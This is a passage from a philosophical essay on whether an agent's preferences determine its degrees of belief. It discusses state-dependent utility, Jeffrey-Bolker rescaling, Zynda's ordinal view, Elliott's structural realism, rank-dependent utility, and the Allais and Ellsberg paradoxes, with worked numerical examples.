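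The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead ask the agent to suppose that the probabilities are different. Their method uses lotteries with stated probabilities over outcomes such as "she survives and I have $1 million". Mr Smith's own credence that she will survive the operation is irrelevant to these lotteries, so his preferences among them measure only his utilities. Let the best of the four outcomes below be worth 100 and the worst 0.

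| Hypothetical outcome | Mr Smith finds it as good as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| She survives and he wins $1 million | | 100 |
| She survives and he wins nothing | a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst | 90 |
| She dies and he wins $1 million | a 5% chance of the best outcome and a 95% chance of the worst | 5 |
| She dies and he wins nothing | | 0 |

The money adds 10 units of utility if she survives and 5 if she dies. Suppose his bets show that he values a bet paying $1 million if she survives twice as much as one paying $1 million if she dies. The difference in utility fully explains the 2:1 ratio, so his credence in her survival is 1/2.

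The calculation works only if his actual and hypothetical preferences agree about which prizes are better within each state. It also doesn't work for the devastated husband, since his credence in his wife's death has no effect on how he bets. But hypothetical lotteries can show why he ignores bets on her death. If he doesn't care about money in the hypothetical outcomes where she dies, we can't infer from his indifference how likely he thinks her death is. If he does care about money there, he must think the operation can't fail.

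These measurements require preferences that nobody could act on. Mr Smith can compare a situation in which his wife has certainly survived with one in which she has certainly died, but he can never choose between them. We could make the questions more like real choices by restricting them to lotteries with the same chance of survival, for instance by asking how he would bet if he thought her chance was 1/3. But then the rescaling would be possible again, because the observer would see only one set of probabilities at a time.

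In his earlier paper, Baccelli concluded that for agents without influence over events, any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. The later paper finds an exception among agents that don't maximise expected utility. An agent that follows *maxmin expected utility* has a set of probability functions and values each act at its lowest expected utility across that set. If its probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, it evaluates a ticket on rain using 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather, and a ticket on dry weather using 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather. Because it uses different probabilities for different tickets, the argument about the archer applies even though the agent has no influence over the weather.

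This exception may identify the set of probabilities without identifying the agent's credences, because the range from 0.3 to 0.6 could reflect the agent's beliefs, a dislike of uncertainty, or both. The solution also requires that utilities don't depend on the act. It doesn't help with agents that maximise expected utility, whose choices reveal less about their credences because these agents use the same probabilities for every act.

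### Jeffrey's theory

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey set out a decision theory in which agents rank propositions by how much they would welcome learning that they are true. The theory doesn't assume that the same prize is available in different states. "It rains and I have $10" and "it snows and I have $10" are two propositions, and an agent can value them differently. Savage proposed the same approach for Mr Smith, but Jeffrey's theory doesn't need the impossible acts.

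In this theory, the *desirability* of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true,

des(A or B) = (prob(A) · des(A) + prob(B) · des(B)) / (prob(A) + prob(B))

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for preferences of this kind. It leaves the probabilities less than unique, because we can replace both functions as follows:

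prob′(X) = prob(X) · (*c* · des(X) + *d*)

des′(X) = (*a* · des(X) + *b*) / (*c* · des(X) + *d*)

The numbers must satisfy *ad* − *bc* > 0, and *c* can be positive or negative. The same factor, *c* · des(X) + *d*, must appear in both formulas, and it must be positive for every possible proposition X. It must also equal 1 for a tautology, such as "it rains or it doesn't", so that the tautology still has probability 1.

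Give the tautology a desirability of 0, so that *d* is 1, and let *a* be 1 and *b* be 0. Suppose A and not-A each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 0.4 and −0.4. If *c* is 0.5, the factor is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for not-A:

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| not-A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −1/2 |

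The average desirability is still 0, since 0.6 · 1/3 = 0.4 · 1/2. An agent that considered A and not-A equally likely now considers A more likely, although none of its preferences has changed.

This works in general because the product of a proposition's probability and its desirability adds up over mutually exclusive propositions, just as probability does. The new probability is the old one plus *c* times this product, so it adds up too. The new desirability is the same product divided by the new probability, so it obeys Jeffrey's formula. The order of desirability also stays the same, because des / (*c* · des + 1) rises with des whenever the denominator is positive.

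Unlike the rescaling in Savage's framework, this one has only one free number, *c*, that affects the probabilities. If desirabilities range from −1 to 1 and come arbitrarily close to both ends, *c* must lie between −1 and 1, and the probability of A between 0.3 and 0.7. If they range from −1,000 to 1,000 while those of A and not-A stay at 0.4 and −0.4, the probability of A must lie between 0.4998 and 0.5002. If desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, *c* must be 0 and the probabilities are unique, because a positive *c* would give some very bad proposition a negative probability and a negative *c* would do the same to some very good one. Desirabilities that are unbounded in only one direction still allow other values of *c*.

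Preferences identify some features of the agent's credences even when desirabilities are bounded. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The probability of a proposition exactly as desirable as the tautology doesn't change at all. This suggests a way to compare the agent's credences in two incompatible propositions that it finds equally desirable. We form the disjunction of each with a third proposition that is incompatible with both and either better or worse than them. If the agent finds the two disjunctions equally good, it considers the original two propositions equally likely.

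### Adding judgements of confidence

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce adds a separate relation of comparative confidence to Jeffrey's preferences. One such judgement can remove the remaining freedom. If the agent is as confident in A as in not-A, the probability of A must be 0.5, and since A is more desirable than the tautology in our example, *c* must be 0. A strict judgement would only narrow the range of *c*. If the agent is more confident in A than in not-A, for example, *c* must be positive.

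Knowing an agent's comparative confidence helps less to identify her credences in Savage's framework when utilities can depend on the state, because each state can have its own factor. We can describe Mia's preferences with Nora's credences in the three doors (4/8, 3/8 and 1/8 instead of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6) if we multiply utilities by 1 behind door *a*, by 8/9 behind door *b* and by 4/3 behind door *c*. Both women rank every set of doors in the same order, so we can't use Mia's confidence ordering to choose between the two descriptions, though we can use it to rule out descriptions on which she finds *c* more likely than *b*. Elliott's theorem gave her a unique set of credences because it assumes both that utilities don't depend on the state and that her bets reflect her confidence.

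If Mia also compared the doors with a finely divided lottery, her confidence ordering could fix her credences without information about her preferences. But bets on the doors and the lottery tickets would be open to the same rescaling, so the observer would need to find that ordering some other way, most obviously by asking her.

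## The view that only common properties are real

When the value of a prize can vary from state to state, an agent's preferences fit many different credence functions. Even if utilities stay fixed, other credence functions fit if we also change the formula that combines credences with utilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, used an example of this to argue that someone whose credences are not probabilities can have the same preferences as someone whose credences are. Philosophers now associate the example with the further conclusion that credences are nothing more than an ordering of events.

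### Leonard and Maurice

Leonard's credences are a probability function *p*, and he maximises expected utility. Maurice's credences are *b*(E) = 9 · *p*(E) + 1, so they run from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one.

Suppose both men are about to watch the roll of a fair die. Leonard has a credence of 1/6 in each face and 1/2 in an even number. Maurice has 2.5 in each face and 5.5 in an even number. His credences don't add up in the usual way, since three faces at 2.5 make 7.5. He has to subtract 1 each time he joins two events that exclude each other, and joining the three even faces takes two such steps, which gives 5.5.

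Maurice therefore can't use the expected utility formula. Take a ticket worth 10 units on an even number and nothing otherwise. The formula would value it at 5.5 · 10 = 55 if he treated "even" as one event, but at 3 · 2.5 · 10 = 75 if he went through the faces one at a time. He uses a different rule, which multiplies the credence in each event by the utility, as Leonard's does, and then subtracts the utility:

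V(*f*) = Σ [*b*(E) · *u*(*f*(E)) − *u*(*f*(E))]

This gives 5.5 · 10 − 10 = 45 for "even" as one event, and 3 · (2.5 · 10 − 10) = 45 for the three faces.

Suppose both men must choose between a sure prize worth 5 and a ticket worth 10 on an even number and 2 on an odd one. Leonard values the ticket at 6 and the prize at 5. Maurice values the ticket at 45 + 9 = 54 and the prize at 10 · 5 − 5 = 45. Both take the ticket. They also agree about every other choice, because Maurice values every act at nine times its expected utility. We can see this by replacing *b* with 9*p* + 1 in his rule, which reduces the term for each event E to 9 · *p*(E) · *u*(*f*(E)).

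Maurice is a problem for a well-known argument for *probabilism*, the view that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. The argument assumes that rational preferences satisfy axioms like Savage's. Anyone with such preferences maximises expected utility relative to some probability function, and the argument concludes that their credences must be probabilities. But Maurice's preferences satisfy the axioms, just as Leonard's do, and his credences apparently aren't probabilities.

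### From the example to an ordering

Zynda distinguishes four positions on degrees of belief. *Eliminativists* hold that there are none and that we should stop talking about them. *Antirealists* also deny that numerical credences describe a real state of mind, but still attribute them because this helps make sense of people's preferences. *Weak realists* hold that credences are real but have at most the properties that all fitting descriptions share. *Strong realists* hold that exactly one description is true, so somebody with Leonard's preferences has either the credences *p* or the credences *b*, but not both.

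On Zynda's account, the representation theorems can support probabilism for an antirealist or a weak realist. A strong realist needs further arguments to show that the probabilistic description is the true one.

We can set out the route from the example to a purely ordinal view of credence as follows:

1. Leonard's preferences fit both *p* with the expected utility formula and *b* with Maurice's rule.
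2. Nothing in those preferences favours one description over the other.
3. What is real in an agent's credences is at most what all the fitting descriptions have in common.
4. All they have in common is how they order events.
5. So credence is a purely ordinal notion.

Zynda insists on applying the common-properties principle consistently. This means comparing every credence function that reproduces the preferences when combined in some way with some representation of value, not just *p* and *b*.

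We explained earlier that the game show contestants Mia and Nora order the doors the same way but trade prizes at different rates because their credences differ. The ordinal conclusion conflicts with this explanation. If credences are purely ordinal, Mia and Nora have the same credences in the doors. If they also value the prizes alike, the difference in their choices must come from how each combines her beliefs with her utilities.

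### Sets of probability functions

The common-properties principle has a precedent in the work of Bas van Fraassen, who represents an agent's opinion with a set of probability functions rather than a single one. In *How to Read a Representor*, Elliott explains why someone might want to do this. Suppose you are about to draw from an old pack of cards with an unknown number missing. You may well be more confident that the card will be a heart than that the world's population will exceed 12 billion in 2100, or the reverse, but it's hard to believe that there is an exact ratio between the two levels of confidence.

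A set of functions can represent this. If every function in the set gives the heart a higher probability, you are more confident in the heart. If the functions give different ratios, the set doesn't attribute any particular ratio to you. The rule needs a restriction, because every function in the set implies that there is *some* exact ratio, which the set was supposed to avoid. Elliott cites Zynda among those who restrict it. Under this restriction, a claim that something exists counts only if the functions also agree on an instance of it.

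But the functions in van Fraassen's sets, unlike those in Zynda's example, are all probability functions, and we read them all with the same formula. Each would describe a different agent if it stood alone, such as one with a credence of 0.339 in some event and another with 0.341, so it makes sense to rely on what they have in common. Leonard's *p* and Maurice's *b* may instead be two notations for the same state of mind. If they are, the properties they share are a poor guide to that state, just as the words that occur in both the English and French versions of a witness's account are a poor guide to what she saw.

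Comparativists come closer to Zynda's conclusion. They take a set of probability functions to represent only the comparisons of confidence on which all its members agree. In *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, Stefánsson (2016) combines his comparativism with the claim that probabilism is fundamentally a norm for comparative beliefs, not for numbers. Scott's condition on orderings of events would be a norm of this kind.

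This view handles Maurice's case neatly. He and Leonard make the same comparisons between events, so they satisfy the same norms, even though Maurice's numbers violate the laws of probability. However, one can give this reply without accepting that credence consists only of comparisons. Maurice's credences need only have whatever structure the norm requires, even if his numbers represent it differently.

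### Is the probabilistic description better?

An obvious objection is that *p* gives a simpler description than *b*. Leonard has a shorter rule than Maurice, and his credences add up without correction. Zynda says a strong realist could appeal to simplicity, and also to how well a description fits with the rest of what we know.

Simplicity does little to favor the credences *p* over 10*p*, since both use the same formula and differ only in the unit. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks why it would be irrational to believe something to degree 7, and suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention for representing strength of belief, not a norm of rationality. Builes and colleagues, whom Elliott quotes, similarly say that there is nothing "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence, and that 69 or 732.6 would work just as well in a suitable system.

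Even the extra subtraction in Maurice's arithmetic depends on which operation we use to combine credences. Elliott defines an operation that adds two numbers and subtracts a constant. If we use that operation with the constant 1 in place of ordinary addition, Maurice's credences combine as simply as Leonard's.

Observing how the two men respond to evidence also doesn't favour one description over the other, as long as we can translate the rule for learning too. If they find out that the die has landed on an even number, Leonard divides his credence in a six by his credence in an even number, which gives (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Maurice can subtract 1 from each of his credences, divide the results, multiply by nine and add 1. His new credence in a six is 9 · (1.5 / 4.5) + 1 = 4, which is also what we get by translating Leonard's 1/3.

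Simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another only if they disagree. Metres may be easier to calculate with than inches, but that doesn't make "the table is 2 metres long" truer than "the table is 79 inches long". So before asking whether *p* is a better description than *b*, we need to know whether they disagree.

In a 2008 paper, Alan Hájek considers the objection that choosing between probability functions and transformed functions with transformed rules is a matter of convention. He gives what he calls a "perhaps flat-footed reply", that probabilism is defined in terms of Kolmogorov's axioms, and a function that isn't additive isn't a probability function. He adds that anyone who wants probabilism to cover the transformed functions and rules should say so in the definition.

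*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* responds that we don't need to change the definition. Elliott thinks credences are probably patterns of connection between neurons, which we pick out by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour. They aren't functions from events to numbers, so they can't literally obey Kolmogorov's axioms. Probabilism is better understood as the claim that rational credences have a structure that some probability function can accurately represent. If *b* represents the same credences as *p*, those credences meet this requirement, even though *b* isn't a probability function. Hájek's reply works only if we also assume that at most one function can represent a person's credences correctly.

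I think Elliott is right about this. It means we can accept that nothing in Leonard's preferences favours *p* over *b*, because there may be nothing to decide between the two. The argument for the ordinal view then depends on how we treat two descriptions of the same thing.

### Lengths on a multiplicative scale

Elliott's main objection to the common-properties principle comes from the measurement of length. We can number lengths so that laying two sticks end to end multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, for example by assigning 10^x to a length of x metres. A 1-metre stick then gets the number 10 and a 2-metre stick gets 100. Laid end to end, they get 10 · 100 = 1,000, the number for 3 metres.

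The metre scale and this multiplicative scale represent the same lengths. But the number for a 2-metre stick is twice the number for a 1-metre stick on the metre scale and ten times on the multiplicative scale, and the numbers add up only on the metre scale. If only the properties shared by both scales were real, a 2-metre stick wouldn't really be twice as long as a 1-metre stick. It clearly is, but "twice as long" corresponds to a different numerical relation on each scale. On the multiplicative scale, one stick is twice as long as another if its number is the square of the other's.

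Elliott calls a way of using numbers to represent such relations a *format*. When we change the format of a quantity, we also have to rewrite the laws that mention it. According to Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring equals its stiffness multiplied by the distance of the stretch. If a spring has a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre and we haven't stretched it, the distance is 0 metres and the force is 0. On the multiplicative scale the number for that distance is 1, so the old formula would wrongly give a force of 2 newtons. We avoid this by also giving each force the number 10 to the power of its value in newtons. In the rewritten law, which is equivalent to the original, the number for the force is the number for the distance raised to the power of the stiffness.

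We can do the same with credences. Elliott describes an agent whose credences are 10 to the power of *p*. The agent values an act by raising the credence in each event to the power of the act's utility in that event, then multiplying the results. The ticket worth 10 on an even number and 2 on an odd one gets 10⁶, and the sure prize worth 5 gets 10⁵. In general, the value of an act is 10 to the power of its expected utility, so this agent has the same preferences as Leonard and Maurice.

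| Credence function *c* | Six | Even number | Certain event | Combining exclusive events | Value of an act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | add | Σ *c* · *u* |
| 10*p* | 1.67 | 5 | 10 | add | Σ *c* · *u* |
| 9*p* + 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | add, then subtract 1 | Σ (*c* · *u* − *u*) |
| 10ᵖ | 1.47 | 3.16 | 10 | multiply | Π *c*ᵘ |

We can work out from each row that an even number is three times as likely as a six. In the top two rows, we divide the credence in an even number by the credence in a six. In the third, we first subtract 1 from both, which gives 4.5 / 1.5 = 3. In the bottom row, the three appears as an exponent, since 3.16 is the cube of 1.47.

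The common-properties principle works well when all the descriptions have the same format. Lengths in metres and inches have the same ratios, and those ratios are real. Elliott's own definition of a *meaningful* feature is a common-properties test, restricted to functions that use the expected utility formula. So the dispute is about which descriptions we should compare, and the analogy with length is a good reason not to compare numbers across formats.

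### Do all the descriptions share an ordering?

Even if we apply the common-properties principle to every description that reproduces Leonard's preferences, we don't get the ordinal view, because some of these descriptions reverse the order.

Let *d* = 1 − *p*. This function gives 5/6 to each face of the die, 1/2 to an even number, 0 to a certain event and 1 to an impossible one. We value an act by summing *u* − *d* · *u* over the events. The ticket worth 10 on an even number and 2 on an odd one has the value (10 − 5) + (2 − 1) = 6, the same as for Leonard. Every other act also has the same value as for Leonard, because *u* − *d* · *u* equals *p* · *u*. So *d* meets Zynda's condition, but it gives higher numbers to less likely events.

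A weak realist will reply that *d* obviously measures doubt, and that if we read low numbers as high confidence, the order is the same as Leonard's. This is true, but we know to read *d* this way only because we know the rule it goes with. If we can use the rule to recover the order, we can also use it to recover the ratios. The credence in an even number is three times the credence in a six, since (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 5/6) = 3.

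The weak realist could instead admit only functions that give higher numbers to events the agent is more confident in. All the remaining functions would then share an ordering, but only because we excluded those with a different one. We could equally well admit only additive functions, which would then share their ratios for the same reason.

The events we can form from the faces of a fair die have just seven different probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Besides reversing their order, we could number these seven levels in any other order and write a rule that looks up the probability for each number before calculating the expected utility. The resulting functions all assign equal numbers to equally likely events, but they have little else in common. In his slides for *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott makes the same point about length, whose different representations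 needn't share ratios, intervals or orderings.

If utilities can depend on the state, an agent's representations need not even agree about which events are equally likely. The agent that was indifferent between a laptop if it rains and a laptop if it stays dry could have credences of 1/2 and 1/2, or of 1/4 and 3/4. Zynda's condition allows "some representation of value", which does not exclude utilities that vary with the state.

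The properties the descriptions share therefore depend on which descriptions we admit. The table starts with an agent whose preferences fit exactly one probability function under the expected utility formula with ordinary utilities.

| Descriptions admitted | What they all share |
|---|---|
| probability functions with the expected utility formula | the exact numbers |
| any credence functions with the expected utility formula | ratios |
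| functions of the form α*p* + β, with α positive and a rule to match | ratios of differences |
| every function that orders events as *p* does, with a rule to match | order |
| every one-to-one recoding of *p*, with a rule to match | which events are equally likely |
| probability functions with state-dependent utilities | little more than which states are possible |

Only the fourth row gives the ordinal view, and the argument gives no reason to choose that row. The representations have less in common than the order of the credences if we admit everything that reproduces the preferences, and more if we keep to the expected utility formula.

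Elliott also suggests that Zynda may not have meant to defend the ordinal view. Zynda writes that credence becomes "a purely ordinal notion", but he may have meant something more like *qualitative*. In measurement theory, a property or relation is qualitative if we can describe it without mentioning numbers. Order is qualitative in this sense, but so is the relation between a stick and two equal shorter ones that match it when laid end to end, so "twice as long" can be a qualitative fact. Zynda's abstract supports this reading, since he writes there of understanding degrees of belief "purely qualitatively" and doesn't mention orderings. On this reading, weak realism is only the view that the numbers themselves aren't real, which is compatible with a real difference between Mia and Nora. Elliott is more concerned with the ordinal reading because other philosophers have generally understood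 weak realism that way.

### When two functions represent the same credences

If a shared ordering isn't the test, realists need another way to tell when two functions represent the same credences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares several answers. Elliott presents affine realism as one reading of a 2015 paper by Joyce, and defends structural realism himself.

| View | Functions that represent the same credences as *p* |
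|---|---|
| numerical realism | only *p* |
| scalar realism | positive multiples of *p*, such as 10*p* |
| affine realism | linear transformations of *p*, such as 9*p* + 1 |
| structural realism | every one-to-one recoding of *p* when used with a correspondingly recoded rule, such as 10*p*, 9*p* + 1, 10ᵖ and 1 − *p* |
| constructivism | any function that belongs to a description with the same preferences, including descriptions with state-dependent utilities |

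Numerical realism, which Elliott calls "the bad view" in his slides, is natural for anyone who thinks of credences as numbers in the head. He notes that students often assume it when they fill in a decision table or try to introspect how confident they are. If an agent did consciously calculate with 0.5, then 5.5 would misdescribe its calculation. But expected utility theory is a claim about how credences, utilities and preferences are related, and it doesn't require anyone to do the calculation.

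Elliott argues that anyone who rejects numerical realism about utilities should reject it about credences too. Decision theorists accept that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary because changing them does not affect the ranking of acts. The same reasoning implies that the unit of credence is arbitrary, so it supports at least scalar realism.

Scalar realists go no further, because we can't put *b* in place of *p* in the expected utility formula and expect the same preferences. Structural realists reply that nobody should expect this, since converting *p* to *b* means rewriting the formula for valuing acts, just as converting lengths to the multiplicative scale means rewriting Hooke's law. The affine realist disagrees with the structural realist less than the table suggests. Affine realists can still recover the fact that an even number is three times as likely as a six by measuring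 both credences from the credence in an impossible event.

### Elliott's test for sameness of structure

Structural realism risks becoming constructivism if we may always adjust the rule for valuing acts to get the original preferences back, so such adjustments need a limit. Elliott therefore compares whole decision theories rather than descriptions of one agent. For him, a theory consists of a rule for valuing acts, the claim that agents prefer acts with higher values, and restrictions on the credences and utilities that agents can have.

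On a realist reading of expected utility theory, credences and utilities are independent causes that together produce preferences. Elliott expresses this independence by saying that we can recombine them. If one agent has the credences *p* and another has the utilities *u*, there could be an agent with both.

A theory with the same structure must preserve this. In the simplest case, we need one dictionary for translating credences and another for translating utilities, and they have to meet two conditions:

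- Each dictionary works number by number. The same number always gets the same translation, whatever the event or consequence and whoever the agent, and different numbers get different translations.
- If we translate any possible agent's credences and utilities, the new theory gives the translated agent the same preferences as before.

Maurice's theory passes. The dictionary translates the credence 1/6 as 2.5 and 1/2 as 5.5, and leaves utilities unchanged. This translation works for every combination of probability function and utility function. It also carries over the restrictions on credences, since Leonard's lower limit of 0 corresponds to Maurice's lower limit of 1. The credences 10ᵖ pass in the same way.

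A state-dependent description of an agent can't be translated term by term into a state-independent one. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/3 in rain and 2/3 in dry weather, and a laptop is worth 12 units to it whatever the weather. We can also describe the agent as having credences of 1/4 and 3/4, if the laptop is worth 16 units in rain and about 10.7 in dry weather. A dictionary can translate the credences, since 1/3 always becomes 1/4 and 2/3 always becomes 3/4, but it can't translate the same utility of 12 as both 16 and 10.7. The two descriptions therefore attribute different states of mind to the agent, even though they fit the same preferences. The same is true, on the usual interpretation, of a description that changes the credences and compensates with an attitude to risk, because expected utility theory has no such attitude to translate.

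The test depends on judgements that we can't derive from the mathematics. To compare theories with different numbers or kinds of parameters, Elliott has to decide which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. He admits that artificial ways of matching them could produce further equivalences, and dismisses these as formal curiosities. This is reasonable for the examples above, but a constructivist can object that preferences alone don't show which matching is natural. Elliott has to rely on a prior view of what credences and utilities are.

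An observer also can't use the test to learn which of two different descriptions is true. The test implies that there is no fact about whether an agent is like Leonard or like Maurice, so nobody needs to find out. When the surgeon bets on his wife's operation, however, there is a fact to find out, and his preferences still don't settle it.

Zynda and Elliott disagree about cases like this. Zynda combines weak realism with the philosopher Patrick Maher's view that attributing probabilities and utilities is essentially a way of interpreting a person's preferences. Elliott, as a realist, rejects Maher's view. The downhearted husband thinks his wife is as likely to die as to survive. Another husband in the same position might think her survival twice as likely as her death, and value money the same whether or not she lives. The two husbands would accept and reject exactly the same bets. If attributing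 credences is only a way of interpreting preferences, any description of one husband fits the other equally well. On Elliott's view, they have different opinions about whether she will live.

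## Agents who do not maximise expected utility

Both husbands maximise expected utility, as have almost all the agents so far, but real people often don't. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that show this. The first is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Some people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If they maximised expected utility and getting nothing had a utility of 0, their first choice would imply that 0.11 · *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 · *u*($5 million), and their second would imply that it is less.

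These choices violate Savage's P2, so his theorem doesn't assign any credences to the people who make them. But these people presumably have credences and use them to choose, as Sven Neth remarks in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*. He also cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete with these two lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

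Most subjects chose the second lottery, although the first *stochastically dominates* it, meaning that the first is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. The subjects probably relied on a rule of thumb that misled them, which is no reason to think that they had no credences.

### Using theorems to define credences

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can't show what credences are, even for agents that satisfy the axioms. Suppose a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the blow.

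To exclude such cases, we have to assume that the theorem's numbers describe the agent's mind. If this is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get extra utility from a good bargain, but if we count every habit and impulse as part of utility, it becomes trivial that people maximise it.

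Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if people approximately maximise expected utility, other theories that are no more complicated in kind approximate their choices better. We also have no evidence that the theorem's numbers would describe people's credences if their preferences satisfied the axioms, since nobody's preferences do.

Alternatively, we could define "credence" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Most people would then have no credences, and those who did would maximise expected utility by definition, so there would be no point in advising anyone to do so.

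This is a convincing case against defining credences by a representation theorem. It is a weaker case against measuring them, because a measurement only needs a rule that describes the relevant choices well enough. Elliott (2019) points out in *Betting against the Zen Monk* that most alternatives to expected utility theory keep its basic structure. On these theories too, the more confident you are in rain, the closer the value of a bet on rain is to the value of the prize.

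### Monks with different credences

Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk is indifferent between all options, whatever his credences. Two such monks can have the same preferences but different credences, so they are a counterexample to any definition on which an agent's actual preferences determine its credences. Elliott accepts this. Many nontrivial sets of preferences also fit more than one credence function, so the problem would remain even if any real monk would rather avoid a kick in the shins.

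David Lewis suggested also considering how an agent's preferences would change if it learned something new, but Zee and Zed would remain indifferent whatever they learned. Elliott proposes keeping their credences fixed and asking what they would prefer if they had different desires. Suppose Zee has a credence of 0.7 in rain and Zed has 0.3. If both came to value a laptop at 10 and a pencil at 0, Zee would value "laptop if it rains, pencil if not" at 7, and Zed would value it at 3. As long as their decision theory resembles expected utility theory, any two different credence functions will lead to different preferences for some assignment of utilities.

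Elliott illustrates this with a transparent robot that has one compartment for beliefs and one for desires. Different combinations of settings can produce the same behaviour. But if we keep the belief compartment in one state and go through all the settings of the desire compartment, the resulting sets of preferences show what that belief state represents.

This reply saves the view that credences are states with a certain role in forming preferences. It doesn't help an observer who sees only the monks' choices, and Elliott says he isn't addressing that problem. To use his test, we would have to know how a monk would choose if he wanted something. We would also have to know that acquiring the desire wouldn't change his beliefs. The calculation also assumes that both monks maximise expected utility. If Zed were more attracted to risk than Zee, he might value the gamble at 7 as well.

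### Separating credence from attitude to risk

*Rank-dependent utility*, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, allows for attitudes to risk by adding a weighting function *r*. This function rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *x* is better than *y*, and *c* is the agent's credence function, the value of "*x* if E, *y* if not" is

*u*(*y*) + *r*(*c*(E)) · [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]

When there are more than two prizes, we start with the utility of the worst. For each better prize in turn, we add its gain in utility over the next-worst prize, multiplied by *r* of the credence in getting a prize at least that good.

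Suppose *r*(*x*) = *x*², which reduces the weight of uncertain improvements. This can explain Allais's choices. Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million utility 2. In the first choice, the lottery is worth 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 = 0.9901, which is less than the certain million, worth 1. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² · 2 = 0.02, while the chance of $1 million is worth only 0.11² · 1 = 0.0121.

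Suppose this agent has credences of 0.7 in E and 0.3 in not-E. The weights are 0.49 and 0.09, so if a laptop is worth 10 and a pencil 0, a bet on E is worth 4.9 and a bet on not-E is worth 0.9. The same choices fit an agent with credences of 0.49 and 0.09 and no special attitude to risk, or one with credences of about 0.24 and 0.008 that is attracted to risk because *r* is the square root. We can only identify *r*(*c*(E)) from the choices, so we can change *c* in any way that preserves order, provided we change *r* to compensate.

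(Ramsey's way of measuring utilities also fails for this agent. Something as good as "laptop if H, pencil if not" has a utility of 2.5 instead of 5, since *r*(1/2) = 1/4. An observer can avoid this error by varying the prizes while E always carries the better one. The weight of E is then the same in every comparison, so it cancels when we compare differences in utility.)

Requiring credences to be additive rules out 0.49 and 0.09, because they don't sum to 1, but it still allows 0.6 and 0.4, with a function for which *r*(0.6) = 0.49 and *r*(0.4) = 0.09. To rule these out, we need more events, such as those in the fair lottery with 100 tickets. If the agent finds a bet on E exactly as good as a bet on 70 of the tickets, then by additivity its credence in E is 0.7, whatever *r* is, because the same function applies to both bets. Since the bet on E is worth 4.9, *r*(0.7) must be 0.49.

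*r* never changes the order of events. So if only one probability function fits that order, additivity identifies *c*, and the values of the bets then give *r*. Without additivity, the comparison with the tickets shows only that the agent has the same credence in E as in the 70 tickets together, which could be 0.7 or 0.49.

These describe agents with different credences. One would be fairly confident in E and dislike risk, while the other would have little confidence in either E or not-E and not mind risk at all.

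When the ordering fits several probability functions, additivity isn't enough. The game show contestants Mia and Nora have the same ordering of the doors, and we distinguished them by their exchange rates between prizes. This only worked because we assumed that both maximise expected utility. We can also describe Mia's preferences with Nora's credences, using a weighting function with these values:

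| Nora's credence | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

The weights are Mia's own credences, so every act has the same value as before. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks door *b* is twice or three times as likely as door *c*, unless we already know her attitude to risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

The lottery method assumes that agents treat bets on E and bets on lottery tickets alike. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that suggest people don't. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four tickets:

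| Ticket | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. According to Savage's definition of "more likely", they find red more likely than black, and "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow". A probability function that fits these judgements has to satisfy

*p*(red) > *p*(black)

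*p*(black) + *p*(yellow) > *p*(red) + *p*(yellow)

Subtracting *p*(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality gives *p*(black) > *p*(red), which contradicts the first. Applying a weighting function to the probabilities doesn't remove the contradiction, because it preserves their order. Changing the utility function for money doesn't remove it either, since there are only two prizes and everyone prefers $100 to nothing.

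Several other descriptions fit the choices:

- The person follows maxmin expected utility, with probabilities for black anywhere between 0 and 2/3. The lowest chances of winning are then 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D.
- The person's credences aren't additive. For example, they could be 1/3 in red, 1/4 in black, 1/2 in "red or yellow" and 2/3 in "black or yellow".
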